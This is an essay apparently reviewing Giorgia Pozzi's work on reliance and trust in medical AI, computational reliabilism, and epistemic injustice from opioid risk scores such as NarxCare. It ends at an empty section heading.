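# Giorgia Pozzi on trust in medical AI and the responsibility of clinicians

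## When clinicians may rely on a diagnostic system

Giorgia Pozzi is a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. She works on the ethics and epistemology (theory of knowledge) of machine learning in medicine, where software learns patterns from large numbers of past cases and uses them to produce diagnoses, risk estimates or treatment recommendations. Born in Cesena, Italy, she studied in Munich and took her doctorate at Delft in 2024 under Jeroen van den Hoven and Juan Manuel Durán. Her dissertation, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, criticized writers on medical AI for discussing privacy, bias and responsibility at length while largely neglecting how these systems affect patients as people who know things and can tell them to others.

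Philosophers call this kind of harm epistemic injustice. The term comes from Miranda Fricker, who described two forms in 2007. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Pozzi's example is a physician who dismisses a woman's account of her symptoms because he thinks women tend to complain. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot understand an experience or explain it to others because the shared concepts they need are missing. Fricker's best-known example is women who were sexually harassed before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed. Pozzi extends both ideas to consultations in which a doctor uses a machine's output, such as when a doctor disbelieves a patient because of a risk score. To judge such a doctor, one first needs to know when doctors have good grounds to rely on the output.

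In their survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) separate three notions that people conflate in ordinary speech. Reliance is the expectation that a person or thing will go on performing as it has. People rely on a bus that always comes on time, and they feel disappointed if it fails them. Trust is reliance plus what the philosopher Katherine Hawley called an "extra factor", such as an expectation of goodwill, commitment or responsibility. A patient who trusts her physician expects him to act in her interest as well as to prescribe correctly, and she may rightly feel betrayed if he does not. Trustworthiness is whatever makes a person, system or institution worthy of trust. Someone can be trusted without being trustworthy. For example, Zholia Alemi's patients very likely trusted her, although she practised as a psychiatrist in Britain for over 20 years without a medical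 qualification.

The survey also describes a case that tests these points. A system makes various cancer diagnoses that agree with those of human oncologists, and doctors come to rely on it. Then it classifies a patient who has cancer as healthy. The question is whether the doctors are still entitled to rely on it.

Some invented figures, which are not Durán and Pozzi's, show why this is hard. Suppose 1,000 people come for diagnosis and 100 of them have cancer. The system has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95 of the 100 cancers and misses 5. Suppose it also correctly clears 95% of the 900 healthy people, which is 855. It then gives 860 "healthy" results, of which 99.4% are right. By most standards, a "healthy" result is therefore strong evidence that a patient doesn't have cancer, but the doctor has the same evidence about the five patients whose cancer the system missed.

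For many diagnostic systems, nobody can say how the system reached its result. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, meaning that human beings cannot survey the computation. If someone halts a deep neural network (a model with many layers of adjustable numbers), no person or team can account for the values of all its variables, reconstruct the previous step or work out the next one. Durán and Pozzi distinguish this from methodological opacity, which comes from complicated or proprietary coding practices, and from semantic opacity, which is the difficulty of matching what goes on inside the program to anything in the world.

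### Opening the black box

Most people propose transparency as the answer to opacity. Transparency here means revealing enough of an algorithm's inner workings to give someone a reason to believe its output. This usually requires a second program, called an interpretable predictor, to identify the inputs that most influenced the result. One such tool, LIME, can show that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a prediction of flu and that "no fatigue" counted against it.

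Durán and Pozzi give a fuller example from outside medicine. A model classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall in the low-income group. A report that measured the influence of each input was useful for checking whether the model had discriminated against him. It showed that marital status, relationship and education had influenced the result most, rather than his ethnicity or country of origin.

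But the second program may be biased, it may overlook an important part of the mechanism, or its makers may have tuned it to suit their interests. Checking it requires a third program, which raises the same doubts, and so on. This transparency regress can end in two ways. One is to continue until some predictor is simple enough for people to inspect and audit in full, but by then there are too many interpreters for the exercise to be useful in practice, and someone must still show that justification passes intact from each interpreter down to the next. The other is to stop at some predictor and accept it on faith.

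The regress does not arise for a diagnostic model that people can read directly, because it needs no second program to interpret it. Durán and Pozzi leave such models aside. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants medicine to give up black boxes. Durán and Karin Jongsma of University Medical Center Utrecht had already answered her in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), where they ask whether building only interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI. That depends on how much accuracy a readable model gives up, which presumably varies from task to task. Even for a black box, one can test an interpreter without building another, by changing the inputs it flags and checking whether the diagnosis changes. But a doctor who accepts an explanation because it has passed such tests already concedes a good deal to the rival approach.

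Durán and Pozzi's other objection, that seeing how an output arose does not show that it is correct, seems to me free of these complications. A doctor may learn that the system classed a mole as melanoma because it was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm, and still not know whether it is a melanoma. Durán and Pozzi also give the example of a neural network that sorted identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a reported accuracy of about 95%. One could trace each classification to the curve of a mouth or the distance between the eyes without learning anything about the causes of crime.

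### Reliability without an explanation

The rival approach is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek developed in 2018 for computer simulations. One of them also co-wrote the survey that compares it with transparency. The approach extends the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains. A reliabilist looks for evidence that a system's outputs are usually right, without examining how the system produces them.

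Durán and Jongsma illustrate the idea with an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe that a given dose is right because a reliable algorithm produced it. In the formal version, the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable one that has so far been lucky. This claim compares systems but doesn't set a level of reliability that is good enough for patients. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that yields outputs of scientific value "more often than not", which, taken literally, would include a system that is right 51% of the time. Whether clinicians may rely on a system therefore depends almost entirely on the evidence of its reliability and how strong that evidence is required to be.

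Durán and Pozzi sort that evidence into three kinds of "reliability indicator":

- **Technical performance** covers design, coding, the handling of data, and tests of accuracy and robustness, together with the question of whether those tests suit the purpose.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** concerns how theories, hypotheses and established findings enter the algorithm or the data behind it.
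- **The social construction of scientific beliefs** is their name for scrutiny by others: debate, replication where possible, and independent testing by bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

The face classifier shows why accuracy alone cannot justify relying on a system. It scores well on accuracy, but no accepted theory connects the shape of a mouth with crime.

Their example of scrutiny is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that BenevolentAI's drug-discovery system identified in 2020 as a candidate for treating COVID-19. Favalli and colleagues then warned that it might increase herpes infections in certain groups of patients. The team using the system agreed and urged caution in recommending the drug for those patients. Nobody had to inspect the algorithm, and the revised claim was better supported than the original. The example fits diagnosis less well, though, because many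 experts can debate a proposed drug in journals, whereas a scan result concerns one patient and may have only one reader.

Durán and Pozzi raise two difficulties. One is the missed cancer. By reliabilist standards the system is still reliable after the error, because the theory tolerates occasional mistakes. They leave open whether doctors may carry on as before or must re-examine the conditions under which the system works. The answer seems to depend largely on the kind of error. The miss may be one of the five in a hundred that everybody expected, in which case doctors have learned nothing new about the system, or the system may always miss a certain rare tumour, which would be very important to know. A doctor cannot tell from a single case which of these is true.

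Durán and Pozzi call the other difficulty the "tyranny of the few". Nobody is likely to have all the relevant indicators for a given system, so people rely too heavily on the few that happen to be available. For example, a hospital that has only an accuracy figure will judge the system by that alone. More, and more varied, indicators would help, but they say it is unclear how many are enough.

They still conclude that computational reliabilism is a suitable way to establish reliance, because its indicators come from independent sources, so a flaw in one need not affect the others, and because people take an active part in producing them. They add that researchers should deal thoroughly with reliability before asking whether anyone can trust AI in the moral sense, which is a sensible order. Their argument better supports a conclusion about what kind of evidence to collect than one about when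 a doctor has collected enough.

### From believing a result to acting on it

Durán and Jongsma themselves insist that a doctor who rightly believes a result must still decide what to do. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Physicians who accept this prediction can still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Reliability justifies believing the result, but acting on it requires further reasons, including the patient's values, so doctors should not follow even a reliable system blindly.

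Critics doubted that the two can be separated so clearly. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that a program that seems only to diagnose may rely on assumptions about what counts as a healthy or normal body. A program that recommends chemotherapy may have a built-in judgement about how much pain is worth how much extra life, and if the program is opaque, neither patient nor clinician can identify and question that judgement. They also mention automation complacency, the well-documented tendency to overestimate the reliability of such tools. Finally, they note that the original article calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, even though its main thesis is that reliabilism does not require transparency.

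In Véliz and colleagues' best example, an algorithm becomes less accurate over time. It correctly leans towards a diagnosis of severe cancer in doubtful cases from one zip code, where a toxic factory raises the risk. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still leans the same way, and patients have surgery they do not need. This overtreatment is hard to spot because removing a tumour that would never have caused trouble looks like a success. They think that only randomised controlled trials, not the reliability indicators, would reveal it.

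In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that they never meant the list of indicators to be complete. Others may add to it and rank its items, and different indicators provide different degrees of trust. (The 2026 paper on complementarity adds how well human and machine perform as a team.) Durán and Jongsma also say that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable given the diagnostic procedure, understand the input data and its quality, and watch for decline in their own skills, but they agree that physicians need not also be programmers.

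The reply does not address the factory example or the awkward sentence about transparency. An open list could presumably include trials and regular re-testing, which would answer the factory objection. But reliability would then hold only for a particular place and period, and someone would have to keep re-establishing it. Durán and Jongsma had already partly conceded this when they noted that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

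Sune Holm, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, considers the gap from the patient's perspective. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm 2023) contrasts two positions. On the Validation View, a clinician may use an opaque output if the system has met medicine's standards for the safety and reliability of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output.

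The Validation View draws on a respectable analogy with drugs. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) credits an influential 2019 article by London with proposing to treat opaque machine learning the same way. Véliz and colleagues had noted that the comparison weakens because many algorithms change as they take in new data, whereas aspirin works as it always did.

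Holm's own objection concerns shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate together on shared information. In one example, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why the system ranked this operation above a less drastic one. Holm considers this a serious gap, but allows that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough without an explanation.

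Durán and Jongsma would answer that the doctor has to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. This answer works if the doctor can find independent medical reasons for the operation, because then the ranking has only prompted a conversation that could have happened anyway. If the ranking rests on a pattern that nobody can state, Holm seems right that the patient is missing something she needs. The cancer-detection case is in between, because the patient's values have no bearing on whether a tumour exists but do matter in deciding what to do about a doubtful scan.

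### Whether trust in a machine makes sense

This section concerns reliance. Durán and Pozzi report a separate dispute over whether anyone can trust an AI system in the fuller sense, but they don't take a side.

Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that "trustworthy AI" is a mistake and that people should say "reliable AI" or drop the phrase. On his account, machines have no goodwill, and they are not the kind of thing that ought to honour a commitment or deserves blame for failing to. Trust can be defined more thinly as a rational bet that the system will perform, but that is just reliance. Joshua Hatherley reaches the same conclusion in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*. He argues that we can rely on AI systems but not trust them, because relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging what they ought to do. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt are more worried about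 consequences. They warn that if accuracy becomes the measure of trust, physicians who are sometimes less accurate than a machine will seem less trustworthy, and the moral part of trust will gradually be lost.

Durán and Pozzi find the sceptics' arguments against trust in AI convincing enough to need an answer. But they also say that ruling out such trust may feel unsatisfactory, because these systems already do so much to shape relations between people. They are just as critical of those who defend trust in AI.

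Andrea Ferrario and colleagues propose an account of "simple trust". A physician starts by checking a system's recommendations. After enough good experiences, she relies on it without checking, and they say she then trusts it. The account doesn't require the machine to have feelings or duties. Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should become trust when monitoring stops, since people rely on plenty of things they never check. One might add that a physician who has stopped checking would let through errors like the missed cancer.

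Georg Starke and colleagues instead attribute a minimal kind of agency to the machine. They borrow Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which a resident cannot remove from the lock without locking the door, so the key helps enforce a rule of the house. If a key can be an agent in this weak sense, so can an AI system, and people can then assess its reliability, competence and, in a weak sense, intentions. People have less reason to trust the intentions of a system with discriminatory effects. Durán and Pozzi wonder how minimal this agency is, and whether it could ever support what people expect of those they trust.

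Other accounts place the trust in the people who build the system. Durán and Pozzi have doubts about those too, and in their survey they endorse no account of the extra factor. They observe that all the defenders of trust in AI they discuss presuppose some form of reliability.

In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025) ask what happens to trust between doctor and patient when that reliability is hard to check. They accept that trust is reliance plus something more and deny that AI can be trusted in this sense. They use three hypothetical cases to ask whether a doctor could assess a system's verification and validation, its robustness, and its record of past use. These are three of the four indicators that Durán and Formanek first proposed and that Durán and Jongsma later applied to medicine.

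They think the doctor can assess all three with a system that marks suspicious areas of skin for melanoma, and that using it may strengthen the patient's trust. This looks a little optimistic. A doctor who removes a flagged mole soon learns whether the system was right, but a mole it cleared may never go to the laboratory, so the dangerous errors take the longest to discover. When a system predicts the course of Alzheimer's disease, the doctor can judge whether the forecast is plausible but must wait, perhaps for years, to see whether it was correct. When a psychotherapy chatbot works largely without the doctor, the doctor can check little except whether its replies sound reasonable.

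Buhr and colleagues call the result a "reliability gap", meaning that neither doctor nor patient can independently verify that the system is reliable. The patient then relies on the doctor, who stands in for the system, and the doctor relies on the institutions that tested and approved it. The three cases are thought experiments, so they do not measure anyone's trust. The paper does cite an online study in which participants trusted a human doctor more than either a doctor working with an AI system or the system alone, but this shows how people feel, not whether their trust is justified. Buhr and colleagues worry that relying on doctors in this way asks too much of them, since they must vouch for the system but are rarely experts in AI.

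## Opioid risk scores and patients who are not believed

Many doctors in the United States already use NarxCare, a commercial system that they cannot check. It scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids, the strong painkillers at the centre of the country's addiction crisis. Doctors and pharmacists see the score next to the patient's other records. NarxCare, produced by Appriss (now called Bamboo Health), is an algorithmic form of prescription drug monitoring programme (PDMP). These programmes began using electronic databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs in the 1990s, and algorithms that score patients came later. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) cites a count of 13 states that require health workers to consult PDMP records, while doctors in other states check them only when something looks suspicious.

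The company does not disclose how it weighs the inputs to its scores. Its critics rely mostly on the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, who reported in 2022 that the inputs include how far patients travel to a doctor or pharmacy, how many prescribers they have, how they pay, and whether they have a criminal record or a history of sexual abuse. Her list is not a published specification, and outsiders cannot reproduce the scores to check it. If she is right, several of the inputs have innocent explanations, as Pozzi (2023) points out in *Automated opioid risk scores*. People in rural areas travel further, and seriously ill people see more specialists. Women report sexual abuse more often than men, so that input would tend to raise women's scores.

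Both articles discuss a woman called Kathryn, whose story the journalist Maia Szalavitz told in *Wired* in 2021. Kathryn has endometriosis, which causes severe abdominal pain that opioids mostly controlled. In July 2020 a hospital sent her home while she was still unwell and told her she was probably not aware "of how high some risk scores are in your chart". Her gynaecologist stopped treating her, and pharmacies turned her away. Kathryn had never misused drugs. She worked out that her record included strong medicines for her sick pets, but she could not find a way to clear it.

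Bamboo Health says that its scores should "aid, not replace" medical decisions and that nobody should deny a patient medication because of a score alone. Pozzi replies that daily practice contradicts this, partly because doctors who prescribe to high-scoring patients risk their own licences.

### How a score becomes a measure of honesty

Pozzi's argument starts with how doctors judge pain. When an X-ray shows a broken bone, the doctor hardly needs to ask whether the patient is honest. With chronic pain, the patient's report may be the only evidence, and the doctor must decide whether to believe it. People in that position look for what Miranda Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness, such as being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England.

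A risk score looks like a much better marker because it is a number from a computer and seems free of the prejudices that surround addiction. Doctors therefore come to treat it as a measure of the patient's honesty. If a patient with a high score says she has never misused opioids, the doctor doubts her rather than the score. Saying more doesn't help her, because the score has already led the doctor to distrust what she says.

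Pozzi accepts that a doctor may distrust a patient for good reasons, but she denies that the score is a good enough reason. She gives three grounds in a blog post, *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* The first is automation bias, the tendency to give automated outputs too much credit. The second is that the score may reflect correlations that have nothing to do with the drugs this patient takes, especially if the patient belongs to a disadvantaged group. The third is that the same error affects many patients and is harder for any one doctor to notice and correct.

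Doctors apply findings about groups to individuals all the time, and a high score could be real evidence, so Pozzi's claim that nobody may legitimately move from a population to an individual without considering that individual's situation needs some care. In a made-up example, 50 of 1,000 pain patients misuse opioids, and a score flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. A flag raises the chance of misuse from 5% to about 30%, which gives the doctor reason to ask more questions. But 95 of the 135 flagged patients, or about 70%, would be telling the truth if they said they had never misused opioids, so a doctor who stopped listening to every flagged patient would be wrong far more often than right.

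### Why better data would not be enough

Some unfair algorithms have a technical fault that is largely fixable. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that an American system for allocating extra care used past medical costs to estimate need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because they had less access to care, so less had been spent on them. A better measure of need would presumably remove much of that bias.

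Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, think that NarxCare has a further problem. A doctor needs to know some things about pain that only the patient can tell her, such as what the pain is like to live with and what the patient's circumstances are. A doctor who does not believe the patient loses this information, even if NarxCare's inputs are accurate and its training data is representative.

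Better data would have lowered Kathryn's opioid risk score by keeping her pets' prescriptions separate from her own. But Kathryn was the one who knew about the pets, so the quickest way to find the mistake was to listen to her. Cleaner records would not have made it any easier for the next patient to report a different error.

In *Automated opioid risk scores*, Pozzi makes a second criticism, which she calls "automated hermeneutical appropriation". Hermeneutical injustice usually involves a missing concept, but doctors already have a concept of addiction and accepted criteria for it. In practice, however, a high score comes to stand for addiction or misuse, and the score depends on choices about inputs, weights and thresholds that neither doctors nor patients can see or change. As a result, the system now partly determines what "addiction" means.

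Pozzi supports this by looking at how people judge the system's success. According to Oliva, it counts as efficient if doctors write fewer opioid prescriptions, even if the patients who go without were never at risk or end up in worse pain. A high score can then no longer match the medical meaning of addiction without anyone noticing.

The charge also explains why Pozzi thinks good doctors are not enough. Fricker hoped that a listener alert to a speaker's disadvantages could partly make up for them. But a doctor who cannot see why Kathryn's score is high, and cannot correct it, can offer her little beyond sympathy. Pozzi concludes that doctors also suffer some epistemic injustice, since they must answer for decisions they could not really shape.

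This argument goes beyond the testimonial one, because clinicians may believe every fact a patient reports and she may still be labelled "high risk" at one clinic after another. It is also more speculative, since Pozzi infers the change of meaning from the system's design and incentives, and a doctor can understand that a risk score is not a diagnosis.

### What the studies measured

The evidence on how clinicians behave is too indirect to fully support the argument. Clinicians in a study by Leichtling and colleagues (2017) reported declining to prescribe to new patients with "worrisome PDMP profiles", except for acute conditions they could verify. Hildebran and colleagues (2014, 2016) interviewed clinicians about their use of the programmes. One kept the programme secret from patients as far as possible. Another would leave the room to fetch the report, and might then refuse a prescription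 to a patient who seemed to be lying. Pozzi calls these styles avoidance and confrontation, and both leave the patient little chance to explain. Interviews like these show that some clinicians behave this way, but not how common it is.

None of the clinicians she quotes mentions a score. They speak of a profile or a report, which suggests that they were reading prescription records. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio quote the sentence from Leichtling and colleagues with a bracketed note that the participants were "clinicians using automated risk scores". In her earlier article, Pozzi described them as "clinicians using PDMPs", which is closer to what the quotation supports. She also cites a 2021 systematic review by Picco and colleagues that reported more refusals of medication and more patients discharged from practices, but it covered monitoring programmes in general.

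These studies give some support to the claim that doctors discount what patients say when monitoring data suggest otherwise. They do not show that a machine-made score makes doctors do this more, and a plain prescription record may do as much harm. But a patient can go through a record with her doctor and point out which prescriptions were for her pets, which she cannot do with a single number whose inputs the company keeps secret. That seems the best reason to expect scores to be worse than records, but someone would have to test it.

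The figure on cancer has a similar weakness. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite Delcher and colleagues (2021) as evidence that NarxCare's inputs wrongly flag people with complex medical needs, because 20% of patients flagged for "doctor shopping" had cancer. Delcher and colleagues studied commercially insured patients from 2010 to 2017, using a simple rule rather than NarxCare's algorithm. The rule picks out people who obtain controlled drugs from at least five prescribers and five pharmacies within 90 days. In 2017, nearly a fifth of the people it picked out had a cancer diagnosis.

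This proportion is worrying, and the number of prescribers is one of the inputs that Oliva lists. However, the rule flagged very few people, and the quarterly rate fell by about 73% over the period, from 18.2 to 4.9 per 100,000 enrollees with prescriptions for controlled drugs. The 20% is also not an error rate, since some people with cancer misuse opioids and some of the other 80% surely did not misuse them.

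A study by Cochran and colleagues (2021), which Hummel (2026) reports in *Privilege Under Review*, came closer to testing NarxCare itself. It compared one of NarxCare's component scores, for the risk of opioid overdose, with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance misuse. The patients whom the score over-flagged were more likely to report disability, poor general health and severe pain. This fits Pozzi's concern well, because such patients have strong reasons to need pain relief. But a very ill patient who takes a high dose exactly as prescribed may be at real risk of an overdose without misusing the drug. Some of these flags could therefore be correct about overdose and mislead only a doctor who reads them as a sign of dishonesty.

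### Patients as sources of information

Fricker distinguishes between an informant, who tells people things, and a source of information, from which people can learn things without being told. A patient is normally both. Doctors do nothing wrong by learning about her from a blood test, but she suffers epistemic objectification if they treat her only as a source of information.

Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, illustrate this with an imaginary system that identifies a patient's mole as melanoma, recommends chemotherapy and gives a good explanation. Chemotherapy can cause anaemia, which may call for a blood transfusion, and this patient's values rule out transfusions. The system cannot take her values into account, so if the doctor consults it again, it recommends chemotherapy again, and she can only refuse again. Pozzi and Durán deliberately depart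 from Fricker in concluding that the patient is objectified although nobody is prejudiced against her. They propose building her values into the system so that it can recommend something else, perhaps surgery.

They use the case to criticize the common approach of first asking whether a medical AI's output is well founded and then considering the ethics of acting on it. In their view, ethical facts should also affect what a doctor believes. After the patient's refusal, the doctor should no longer believe that chemotherapy is the best treatment for this patient, though she may still think it is the best treatment for the tumour, since the refusal doesn't change the biology.

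That much is convincing, but the endless loop is less so because it assumes that the doctor cannot depart from the system. An ordinary doctor would respond to the refusal by discussing surgery. Pozzi and Durán defend the assumption by pointing to opioid scores, which American doctors ignore at their own risk, but they describe no comparable pressure to give chemotherapy.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that three constraints keep patients from contributing to their own care. The first is the **objectification constraint**, under which clinicians use the score in place of the patient's account, as Kathryn's hospital apparently did. Lack of time and a culture of efficiency make this more likely.

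The **capacity constraint** concerns how a patient whom doctors repeatedly disbelieve may lose confidence in her own knowledge and become less able to explain what is wrong. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this with the philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument in "Throwing Like a Girl" that girls throw differently because they have absorbed social expectations, not because of their biology.

Under the **self-silencing constraint**, the patient could explain but decides not to. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this testimonial smothering, in which speakers cut their testimony down to what they think the audience can understand. A patient in pain might confirm or deny symptoms but leave out intimate details of her life with the illness because she expects the doctor to dismiss them.

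A doctor may find it hard to tell these last two patients from someone who has little to say, which makes the problem both important and difficult to study. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio have no measurements of either effect. They reason from the interviews by Hildebran and colleagues and from what is "easy to imagine" about repeated disbelief. Both effects are plausible, and researchers could look for them by comparing what patients volunteer before and after learning of a high score.

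Pozzi and Santoni de Sio do not claim that all medical AI silences patients in this way. They say that in radiology, extracting data without the patient's active help seems unproblematic, and testimony may matter less. They chose pain care because the patient's contribution is essential there. This limit seems right for reading a scan, but less so for the treatment decisions that follow.

### Whether an accurate score would still be unjust

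The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several commentaries on Pozzi's testimonial argument in 2023. Nguyen saw merit in it but thought that she had paid too little attention to automation bias, and added that PDMPs could also cause physical harm. Gillett (2023), in a commentary also titled *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, approached the subject from psychiatry, where doctors also depend heavily on what patients tell them. Ferlito and De Proost, in *Ubuntu as a complementary perspective for addressing epistemic (in)justice*, responded to her admission that she had offered no solutions. They recommended Ubuntu, a Southern African idea centred on the close connections between people, as a way to encourage community involvement and responsibility for what happens next. For risk scores, that might mean giving pain patients a say in which inputs a company may use.

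Pozzi (2023) responded to two objections in *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*. The first was that she had failed to connect her argument with automation bias, which some regard as the central problem. This seems a little unfair, since her original article gives overestimation of such systems as the first reason not to judge patients by their scores. The second was that she idealized ordinary medicine, where doctors already disbelieve patients without using such systems, and that the injustice is much the same in both cases. Pozzi had conceded in the original article that doctors can be just as biased. But she argued that an unprejudiced colleague can, at least in principle, correct one doctor's bias, whereas a patient with a wrong score faces that score everywhere and has nobody to appeal to.

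Patrik Hummel, a philosopher at the University of Lucerne, argues that anyone who alleges epistemic injustice needs evidence that it is present and that it makes the system undesirable overall. Giving someone less credibility is not unjust in itself, because she may be a less reliable source on the question than the alternative. Passengers have a strong interest in a safe flight, but a pilot does not wrong them by ignoring their advice on how to fly the plane. A doctor who follows a score out of automation bias may be making a mistake that has nothing to do with prejudice, in which case Fricker's concept does not clearly apply.

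Hummel therefore wants critics to ask how accurate a score is compared with the judgement it replaces, and whether care improves when doctors use it. If a validated score predicted addiction better than patients and doctors could, ignoring their opinions on that point might not be an injustice. He nevertheless agrees with Pozzi about NarxCare. Because its accuracy is doubtful and doctors are under pressure to use it, he concludes that it discredits people who have relevant knowledge. This conclusion is rather hasty by his own standard, because inaccuracy alone does not show prejudice or any other feature that he says can make a loss of credibility unjust.

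Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates whether a patient is likely to misuse opioids from how much pain she is in and what she can't do without medication. A good score could in principle predict misuse better than a doctor, and Hummel's demand for evidence is fair there. But a misuse score isn't designed to measure those last two things, and a doctor who relied on it for them, however accurate it became, would be ignoring the person best placed to know. Hummel allows for something close to this when he says that patients' experience is sometimes indispensable in deciding what the medical problem is. He also warns that a narrow idea of evidence can exclude patients, as with fibromyalgia, where pain persists although the standard tests find nothing.

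### Remedies

Pozzi (2025), in *Dimensions of Algorithmic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, discusses several remedies and says that none fits every case. The first is epistemic humility, which Katz, Graham and Buchman (2025) recommend for AI-assisted pain assessment. People in power would examine their own claims to authority and let other perspectives change their understanding. Medical schools would teach students to treat an AI output as one piece of information to put in context, not necessarily to act on.

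Humility would have helped Kathryn if it had led someone to ask her about the prescriptions. It would not have given that person a way to correct the score, and Pozzi had argued earlier that virtuous listening is not enough when doctors also depend on the system. Training of this kind probably needs to come with a way for patients to see and dispute their records.

Pozzi also wants more realistic public claims about accuracy. She cites Drogt and colleagues (2024), who object to sweeping statements that AI outperforms doctors. Kay and colleagues (2024) suggest that generative AI could help people express experiences for which they lack words. Pozzi thinks this might help patients who struggle to describe their symptoms, provided that nobody gives the AI's version more weight than the patient's. But she notes in the same article that mental health chatbots have served some disadvantaged groups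 poorly, because their experiences do not match the language the systems recognize.

Her last proposal is to arrange clinicians' work so that they reach their own conclusions alongside the system instead of only monitoring it. In pain care, a doctor might talk to the patient and write down a provisional judgement before opening the score. If the score did not match her judgement, the doctor would have a reason to question it and could ask the patient what might explain the difference. This is the most practical of the remedies, but it works only where the doctor has the time and means to form an independent view.

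## Urgent decisions that clinicians cannot check, and disagreement with AI

In intensive care, a doctor may have to act before she has time to form her own view. In 2020 Hyland and colleagues described a system that predicts whether a patient's circulation is about to fail, so that staff can step in early. If it raises an alarm about a patient who looks stable, the doctor cannot check within minutes whether the alarm is correct, and the patient may die if she wrongly ignores it.

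Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) discuss life-critical decisions of this kind in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*. They call the highly digitised workplace in which doctors make these decisions an "artificial epistemic niche". Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023) defined such a niche in *Physicians’ Professional Role in Clinical Care* as a knowledge-intensive environment where people use an information technology to carry out a particular task, such as diagnosis.

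Van den Hoven introduced the idea in 1998, with older computer systems in mind. In *How to be a responsible slave*, Rooksby (2009) summarizes van den Hoven's four conditions. Nobody can follow everything the computers are doing. The user must decide quickly and cannot call in outside experts. The computers may contain errors. As a result, the user cannot question the system as she might question a human expert whose reliability she doubted.

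A person is epistemically dependent on an expert when she has good reason to believe what the expert claims but cannot assess it herself. Van den Hoven took this notion from the philosopher John Hardwig, who depended on physicists in this way for his belief in relativity. Such dependence is common and mostly harmless. According to Pozzi and colleagues, it becomes harmful when a clinician is morally obliged to comply with an AI output because she cannot assess it on the spot.

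### Why the doctor must comply

The argument has five steps, most of which Pozzi and van den Hoven had already set out in 2023:

1. The system is the most advanced support available, so the doctor has a moral reason to follow it unless something outweighs that reason.
2. Only solid grounds that do not come from the system could justify departing from its output.
3. She cannot get such grounds at the bedside, because the system is opaque and time is short.
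4. Departing from the output would therefore be a moral risk that she cannot justify then and there.
5. So she is obliged to comply.

The first step needs more support, since the most advanced system is not necessarily the most accurate. The doctor has a strong reason to follow the system only if somebody has already collected good evidence that it is reliable, as computational reliabilism requires. Without that evidence, following it is also a risk she can't justify.

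The third step usually needs qualifying. Rooksby describes an air traffic controller who sees a plane heading for a runway that the computer shows as clear. The controller may believe her eyes and still act on the computer's information, because it is usually more reliable than she is. Rooksby used the example against van den Hoven's older claim that people in a niche cannot help believing the system. It is a weaker objection to the newer argument, which is about what doctors ought to do rather than what they believe. But a doctor in intensive care can also look at her patient, so she usually has some independent evidence, though not the time to weigh it against the alarm.

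Rooksby also objects that this kind of dependence is too common to be very interesting, because people depend on their mechanics too. That seems right about dependence in general, but judging the case is a doctor's job, and nobody expects a driver to judge the mechanic's work.

This is also why the dependence can be harmful even if complying saves lives. In Pozzi and van den Hoven's view, a doctor in this position has very little room to think critically or take genuine moral responsibility. In an earlier abstract, *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven says that a moral person must think for herself about what is right and account to others for what she did. A doctor who had to comply can tell the family only that the system is usually right. Patients may suffer too. As Pozzi later put it, over-reliance can make clinicians less receptive to reasons that go beyond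 the system's output. Something the patient has just told them might be such a reason.

The obligation may not require an emergency. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, suggests that once clinicians regard an AI system as the expert, they will find it hard to justify ignoring its output. On this view, it would be unethical to prefer a source one knows is less accurate. A doctor can usually take more time over a suspicious mole than over failing circulation, so a system's reputation may create much of the pressure that Pozzi and her co-authors attribute to urgency. Fear of legal liability can add to that pressure.

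### What an independent judgement adds

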